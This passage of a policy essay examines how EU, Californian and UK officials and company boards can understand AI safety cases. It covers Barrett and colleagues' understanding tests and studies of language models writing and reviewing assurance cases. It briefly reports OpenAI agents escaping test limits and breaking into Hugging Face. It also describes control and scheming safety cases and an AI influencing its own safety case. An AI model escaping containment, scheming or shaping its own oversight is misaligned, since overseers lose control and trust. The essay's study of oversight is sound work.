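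*Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, published by the Commission, set out the main European powers. The official could begin with an informal discussion, then make a formal request for information under Article 91. A formal request is worth making because a company can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states.

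The procedural rules make this a strong power. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers are doing. The AI Office could have experts give Model M a thousand attempts at each task and count the successes, instead of trying to interpret three pages of statistics.

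When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they have worked for the company or any other AI developer within the past year. This is a sensible check on their independence, but it could rule out some of the most experienced people, because many outside testers work with developers.

If the new tests raised serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could ask the company to add safeguards. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

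But failing to understand an argument is not enough to stop a release. A British airline or airport that wants the Civil Aviation Authority to approve a change has to wait until the regulator accepts its safety case. Under the European rules, the company decides that the risk is acceptable and may release the model without asking permission. The Commission can block a release in an emergency, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary grounds for thinking that the company has broken the law, and a confusing answer might not meet that test.

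If the company sends its full report 15 business days after release and the AI Office then needs 20 more for its own tests, the results arrive seven weeks after the public started using Model M. The seven weeks don't include the time needed to arrange access and find experts.

One European rule does require companies to write clearly, when they reply to preliminary findings from the Commission that could lead to a fine. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence, and the information it submits must be "clear, well-structured and intelligible". The rule would be more useful if it also covered the Model Report, which officials have to understand before they can make any findings.

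In California, OES could ask the developer for a better explanation, and the developer might well give one to stay on good terms. The Attorney General could sue if the developer published nothing, broke its own framework or made a false statement about catastrophic risk. A weak argument alone doesn't meet any of these conditions. The developer may honestly believe that 4 out of 50 is reassuring, and the law excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Outsiders could criticise the published argument, and a sharp critic might find the gap before any official did, but the summary may omit the detail they would need, such as the number of attempts per task.

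### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK has no equivalent law, but researchers at the government's AI Security Institute work on safety cases. They helped write the template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. An official who compared Model M's case with the template would notice the gap in the hacking argument.

Institute researchers also worked on *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company would not leak confidential information. The evidence comes from a team that builds models to steal data in an imitation of the company's systems. The argument holds only if that team brought out the models' full abilities, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer predicts cautiously from the test results.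 A government reader who knows the sketch can ask about each of these points when a company submits a similar argument.

The drafters of the European Code admire how the institute recruits. They say it has attracted experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by sending headhunters to California, paying unusually well for government and hiring quickly. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Friederike Grosse-Holz has since moved from the institute to the safety unit of the AI Office in Brussels.

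The institute can find a flaw in a safety case but has no regulations to enforce, so it depends on companies to cooperate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then wrote to the government to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and how confident ministers were in the companies' own safety tests (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the same incident from a company's blog post, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

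The institute's research is good evidence that a government can employ people who understand how these arguments work. It is weaker evidence that ministers can understand the arguments themselves, since they would still have to rely on what those people tell them.

### Summaries and the steps they leave out

Many officials who act on these documents will not be specialists. Someone at OES who receives quarterly submissions from several companies needs to know quickly whether anything has changed, and a European commissioner deciding on a recall will not read 186 pages. A summary is clearly better than a report that goes unread. It also gives the official something to ask questions about and is easier to compare across companies. Even the Commission, which has specialists, limits how much a company can write in its defence.

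Summaries, such as the slides at the Nimrod handover, can mislead because the company usually writes them and chooses what to leave out. Model M's developer could write: "Model M solved 8% of hacking tasks, compared with 30% for trainee analysts, and we consider the risk acceptable." Both figures are correct, but nobody could tell from this sentence that the testers allowed only one attempt per task, or that the developer had no evidence that the tasks resemble real break-ins. A writer short of space will naturally keep the result and drop the qualifications.

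What a summary contains probably matters more than how long it is. One page is enough to give the conclusion, the weakest step in the argument and what would show that the conclusion is wrong. Companies that follow the European Code already have to tell the AI Office under what conditions their justification would no longer hold. California could ask for the same information in its quarterly summaries, which would add perhaps a paragraph.

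A company that picked the weakest step in its own argument would be tempted to choose a harmless one. It would be safer for someone outside the company to read the full argument and write that part of the summary. The AI Office has staff who could do this for a commissioner. OES would first need the full risk assessment, which SB 53 does not require companies to send.

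## A trial method for testing whether a decision-maker understands

The European and Californian rules cover what a company must write, but not how well the people who act on it must understand it. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed testing decision-makers on their understanding of a system before they approve it. The test would be separate from the safety case, and other people would mark the answers. The researchers tried the method on an imaginary robotics company and devised 33 tests, but did not give them to any decision-maker, so nobody knows yet whether people who pass make better decisions.

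### Documents that nobody has understood

A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system, because it would have been hard to write otherwise. Barrett and colleagues think this evidence has weakened because developers are in a hurry, which leaves less time for scrutiny, and because AI can now write a document that reads well even if nobody involved has understood it.

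One of the researchers had described the problem a few months earlier in *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026), which borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on programmers who use AI. The debt grows when people produce more working software without gaining the understanding they would need to repair it. They may not notice, because people tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Bloomfield admits that the evidence on epistemic debt comes from programming, not safety work, but a director who has just read a fluent summary of Model M's case could easily be in the same position.

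Some evidence suggests that AI-written cases can look more complete than they are. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* compares cases written by OpenAI's GPT-4o with human-written ones from two earlier studies. GPT-4o's links between claims matched the human links poorly in one set (0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1) and moderately in the other (0.50). Its content seemed to match better, with 99% and 75% of the human-written boxes having a GPT-4o counterpart. But the published formula sets no minimum similarity for a counterpart, and the wording was not very similar on average, so these percentages may mostly reflect how many boxes GPT-4o wrote.

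The low scores for links may also be slightly unfair, because the original data had no links and the researchers had GPT-4o add them afterwards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. Even so, a diagram with plausible boxes and wrong links can mislead a hurried reader, who will probably check only the boxes.

AI can also change what a claim means. In a test reported in the slides *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025), Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real safety cases into simple logical statements and altered or lost the meaning of 36, or about 13%. If mistakes were independent, an argument with three claims would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.87³). Translating the statements back into English exposed many of the errors but could hide others. For example, if the model had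 turned a note about a threat assessment into the claim that the assessment "is adequate", the English version would repeat the mistake and sound sensible.

### Four things to understand

Barrett and colleagues want a decision-maker to understand four things. The questions on the right apply them to Model M.

| What to understand | A question for Model M's board |
|---|---|
| The safety argument | Why do the three reports support the claim that the release is acceptably safe? |
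| The system and its surroundings | Who will use Model M, and what tools can they connect to it? |
| The decision | What is the release for, and what happens if it turns out to be a mistake? |
| The choice of decision | Why is the board considering a public release and not, say, a trial with vetted customers? |

The choice of what to decide is easy to overlook. A director could answer the other three questions well and still be deciding the wrong thing, so Barrett and colleagues treat this choice as a condition for the rest.

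Experts then write an "Understanding Basis", a document explaining why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It starts from a safety case in the Assurance 2.0 style and adds four checks on whether the argument is consistent with itself, whether evidence connects it to the real world, whether its simplifications are close enough to the truth, and whether it agrees with what people outside the project know. Disagreements with outside sources can remain if the experts explain them.

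Model M's case would pass the consistency check fairly easily. It would do worse on evidence, because nothing connects the hacking tasks with real break-ins. Barrett and colleagues also warn that an argument can be consistent for bad reasons, such as leaving out awkward facts or drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly. For instance, a case that covers only paying customers leaves out any contrary evidence about the developer's own staff, who may use Model M with fewer restrictions.

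### Simplifications that are "true enough"

The check on simplifications comes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. *True Enough* (Elgin, 2004) argues that science relies on "felicitous falsehoods", models and idealisations that are false but help people understand. Her later book, also called *True Enough* (2017), treats them as a central part of scientific understanding, not as temporary aids. A review of the book gives the example of astronomers who treat planets as single points when they calculate orbits. This works because a planet's size and detailed structure hardly affect its path.

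Barrett and colleagues distinguish such a simplification from an ordinary assumption. Model M's developer assumes that it has found every serious route to harm, which may be true or false. It also treats 50 test tasks as a stand-in for all hacking, which it knows is not literally true. The stand-in might be good enough for comparing two models, but it is much less clear that it is good enough for deciding on a release, because nobody has measured how far the tasks differ from real attacks. The astronomer, by contrast, knows roughly how large the error in the simplification is and when it would start to matter.

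The researchers applied this check to four simplifications in Google DeepMind's scheming case, and none passed. One simplification was the assumption that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth and situational awareness. Three of the four became defeaters, and the fourth was no longer relevant because the argument had changed. The check was therefore another way to look for flaws, although the outside reviewers had already raised several of the same objections.

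Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, argues that people who put truth at the centre of understanding have plausible replies to Elgin. A board probably doesn't need to settle that dispute, because on either view somebody should know where a simplification is inaccurate and whether the inaccuracy affects the decision.

### The Personal Understanding Statement

In their own document, the "Personal Understanding Statement", decision-makers claim that they understand enough to make the decision. The statement too draws on Elgin, who thinks that people who understand a subject can use what they know, not just repeat it. Decision-makers therefore have to show five abilities for each of the four things they need to understand.

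| Ability | What a director might do with Model M's case |
|---|---|
| Explain | Describe the argument in their own words to someone who has not read it |
| Reason | Say why the top claim needs all three sub-claims |
| Predict | Say what would change if attackers could make a thousand attempts |
| Challenge | Find a reason to doubt the report on the weapons filter |
| Revise | Say how the claim or the release should change if that doubt is correct |

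The statement also lists what the director does not understand, with a note on whether the decision depends on it. Not knowing how the weapons filter works internally could be harmless, because the director may need only its results. Not knowing why 4 out of 50 is a low enough score is more serious. In that case, the director can learn why, justify relying on somebody else, or decline to decide.

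Decision-makers also record any unease they can't yet explain, and someone then investigates it. One participant in the trial was suspicious of how complete the argument seemed. The participant wrote that people can feel they understand a good argument before they do, which is the illusion that worries Bloomfield.

### When relying on an expert is justified

No director can check every part of a safety case, so Barrett and colleagues allow what they call "warranted deference". A director may rely on an expert for a claim if the director understands the claim's role in the argument and can give good reasons for trusting the expert. The director must record each claim accepted this way, so that readers of the statement can see which parts the director understands and which they take on trust.

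What counts as a good reason is less clear. Experts usually earn trust by showing competence in their field, but that competence is not always enough to justify relying on a particular claim. The teacher on the Aspen project, for example, relied on an experienced operator who had never tested his servers under load. A director who wants to rely on a security firm's report about Model M could ask whether the firm examined the servers that will hold the model, whether it has found weaknesses in similar systems, and whether it would lose business by reporting bad news.

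In a large company, the chief executive may rely on the technology chief, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues do not settle how anyone could justify relying on such a chain. Doubts can also get lost along it. If each of three people passes on an important doubt 90% of the time (an invented figure), it reaches the chief executive only 73% of the time (0.9³). A director could shorten the chain by asking an engineer directly what worries them most.

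A director also cannot justify relying on an expert if there are no real experts, which can happen with a new kind of system. In one of the trial's test questions, decision-makers have to say what they would do if they learned that the technical team had not properly understood a risk either.

### The robotics company

In the trial, four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked for 12 weeks, supported by a team leader and Bloomfield. They played the experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. The company's chief executive wants programmers to write the robots' software faster by using an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

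The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's scheming case, but that case covers use inside Google, and its outside reviewers took "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit is $10 million. The team then restricted the agent to RobotCorp's product developers. The bigger change was that the company's head of product development would no longer decide whether to use the agent, only whether to pay for more safety work so that the company could consider using it later.

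Barrett and colleagues see this change as their main finding, because trying to justify their understanding led them to improve both the system and the decision. Postponing the riskier decision seems wise here, but a company could misuse this flexibility by replacing a question its directors can't answer with an easier one. There was no comparison with a team doing an ordinary safety review, which might well have made the same change. The new decision also depends on whether the agent's benefits justify the extra work, which the team admits it did not analyse.

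Checking the argument against outside knowledge seems to have been useful. The team compared it with British government advice on employees who betray their organisations and found that the argument ignored two dangers. The AI might influence RobotCorp's staff, or help an outsider get into the company's systems.

The gaps that participants listed in their understanding may be the most informative result. They recorded ten and judged that the decision depended on seven of them. RobotCorp's target was less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months, and one participant did not understand at all where this figure came from. The participant was hardly to blame, because the safety case does not derive it. Asking people what they don't understand can therefore expose faults in the document as well as gaps in the reader's understanding. These participants had helped to build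 the case over several weeks, so a director who received the finished version would presumably have more gaps.

### Three of the tests

In one of the explanation tests, the decision-maker writes a page about the system and its risks for a production-line worker. The decision-maker passes if a non-specialist who reads the page can answer basic questions correctly and an expert finds nothing misleading in it. This is a better test than asking whether the page is clear, because readers can still get the wrong idea from a clear page.

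In a prediction test, an expert secretly prepares six changes to the situation. For example, a customer might accept losses of only $1 million instead of $10 million. The decision-maker has to predict how the dangers would change and which claims would become weaker. The pass mark is five correct or well-reasoned predictions out of six.

That is a demanding mark for a short test. If each prediction is simply right or wrong, and a decision-maker has a chance *p* of getting each one right, the chance of passing is

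6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶.

Someone who is right 80% of the time would pass about 66% of the time, and someone who is right 70% of the time would pass about 42%. A person guessing between two equally likely answers would pass about 11% of the time. More questions would distinguish these people better but take longer. Allowing "well-reasoned" wrong answers also makes the result depend partly on the examiner.

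In a challenge test, an expert plants two or three serious errors in a convincing analysis, and the decision-maker has to find and explain them all without knowing how many there are. This test comes closest to showing whether someone can judge evidence. Well-argued false alarms don't count against the decision-maker, which is reasonable in a review but could reward someone who objects to nearly everything.

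Barrett and colleagues say they devised tests for all five abilities across all four things to be understood, but the test for revising the safety argument is still missing. Decision-makers would mark five of the other tests themselves, with no independent examiner. Self-marking is hard to defend if people overestimate how well they understand things.

The researchers also considered a much more uncertain decision, whether governments should sign a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. They worked from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that building such an AI with current methods would lead to human extinction. They could still break the argument into claims and look for weak simplifications, but more of the evidence was theory and analogy. They ran out of time to write a Personal Understanding Statement for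 a head of government.

### Time, and another form to sign

The 33 tests would take a director more than 16 hours at half an hour each, plus the time to read the case. Experts would have to prepare the hidden changes and planted errors, mark the answers and write new material for the next model. Barrett and colleagues suggest doing only as much as a decision needs at each stage. A board could test directors only on the claims that matter most to its decision. It could also divide the subjects among its members, as the trial team did, although someone would still have to understand how the parts fit together.

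Without the tests, the Personal Understanding Statement could easily become another signature page. An assistant or a language model could draft one that expresses moderate confidence and lists a few sensible doubts, and directors would soon learn which gaps are safe to admit. The explanation test has some of the same weakness if the director writes the page alone, but predictions about changes that an examiner has kept secret are much harder to fake.

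In the trial's design, the project group decides several of the results by agreement. At a real company, the members of that group might report to the person they were marking, so an outside examiner would be safer, particularly if a poor result could delay a product. Barrett and colleagues would prefer people to use the statement throughout the work instead of signing it at the end. That would give directors time to act on what they learn, but it would also take up more of their time.

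### Language models as reviewers

A director short of time might ask a language model to review the safety case. In the November 2025 study *LLMs as Judges*, Gerhard Yu and colleagues had four models review four published assurance cases. Each model applied the four review steps in the GSN standard to every case, five times with each of three styles of instruction, which produced 960 reviews. One researcher then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

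The table shows average scores with the most detailed instructions, which included an example of a human review. "Accurate" is the researchers' "coherence", which mostly means not inventing things.

| Model | Informative | Accurate | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Every model scored much higher for informativeness than for usefulness. A reader who judged these reviews by how detailed they seemed would have overrated them.

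The models did find real problems. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the safety case for a drug pump offered no support for the claim that the pump prevents overdoses. Gemini noticed this too, but wrongly said that the claim about underdoses also lacked support. All four models sometimes missed claims that had no supporting argument or evidence. Such gaps are among the easiest for a patient human to find, as the open hazards in the Nimrod safety case would have been.

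The models also scored each case for quality, and in most comparisons their scores agreed no better than chance. Yu and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The twelve results ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine were below zero. These figures probably overstate the disagreement, because average scores were mostly close to 3, and such measures tend to be low when everyone gives similar marks. Even so, a board couldn't rely on a good score from one model.

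These results are somewhat uncertain because one person rated all the reviews without an answer key. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so current models would very likely miss fewer unsupported claims. The study provides less evidence about whether a director can tell a good machine review from a bad one, and doing so may not get easier as models become more persuasive.

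Even experts can find it hard to judge a machine's criticism. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examine how two safety experts had rated 171 AI-generated defeaters for a car's cruise control and a protection system at CERN's particle collider. The experts rated how well each defeater said what was wrong, where and why. On the "why" part for the cruise control, they agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57%, so Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was slightly negative:

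(0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02.

Across all parts of the ratings, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. As with the models' scores, this partly reflects how little the marks varied, since each expert gave at least two-thirds of the cruise-control defeaters the top mark for "why".

Rohlinger and colleagues propose using software to judge the defeaters, and report an average accuracy score of 0.84 out of 1. They trained it on defeaters that the experts had agreed about, which are probably the easier ones, so the score is weak evidence of how well the software judges disputed ones. Because the software copies the experts' ratings, a director also can't use it to check whether those ratings were right.

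### Help that builds understanding and help that replaces it

In 2025, Bloomfield used ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to look for defeaters in a project report. Their lists covered similar main risks, but each included points the other did not. Neither model found the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, although both identified its general type. Working through the lists helped with understanding, but Bloomfield warns that using models this way can be "somewhat addictive" and "displace actual thinking effort". This is one expert's experience, not an experiment. The risk of displacing thought is probably greater for a director, who may have no defeater of their own to compare with the list.

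A director who relies on a model's review should justify that reliance as they would for a human expert. They would need to know how often the model misses serious flaws in similar safety cases, and whether a second model would make the same mistakes because it learned from similar data. They would also need to know whether the model is reviewing a system built on itself. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI working inside a company could influence the safety case. They see tests of human understanding as some protection against documents that are easy to accept but hard to understand.

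When a director uses the model probably matters too. A director who writes down their doubts about Model M's case before asking for the model's list can see what they missed, while one who starts with the list may never find out what they would have noticed alone. Bloomfield suggests checking whether people can still defend their reasoning without the automated help. Suppose the model points out that the testers allowed only one attempt at each hacking task. If the director can't explain why that matters without asking the model again, they have a better list of questions but don't yet understand the case any better.
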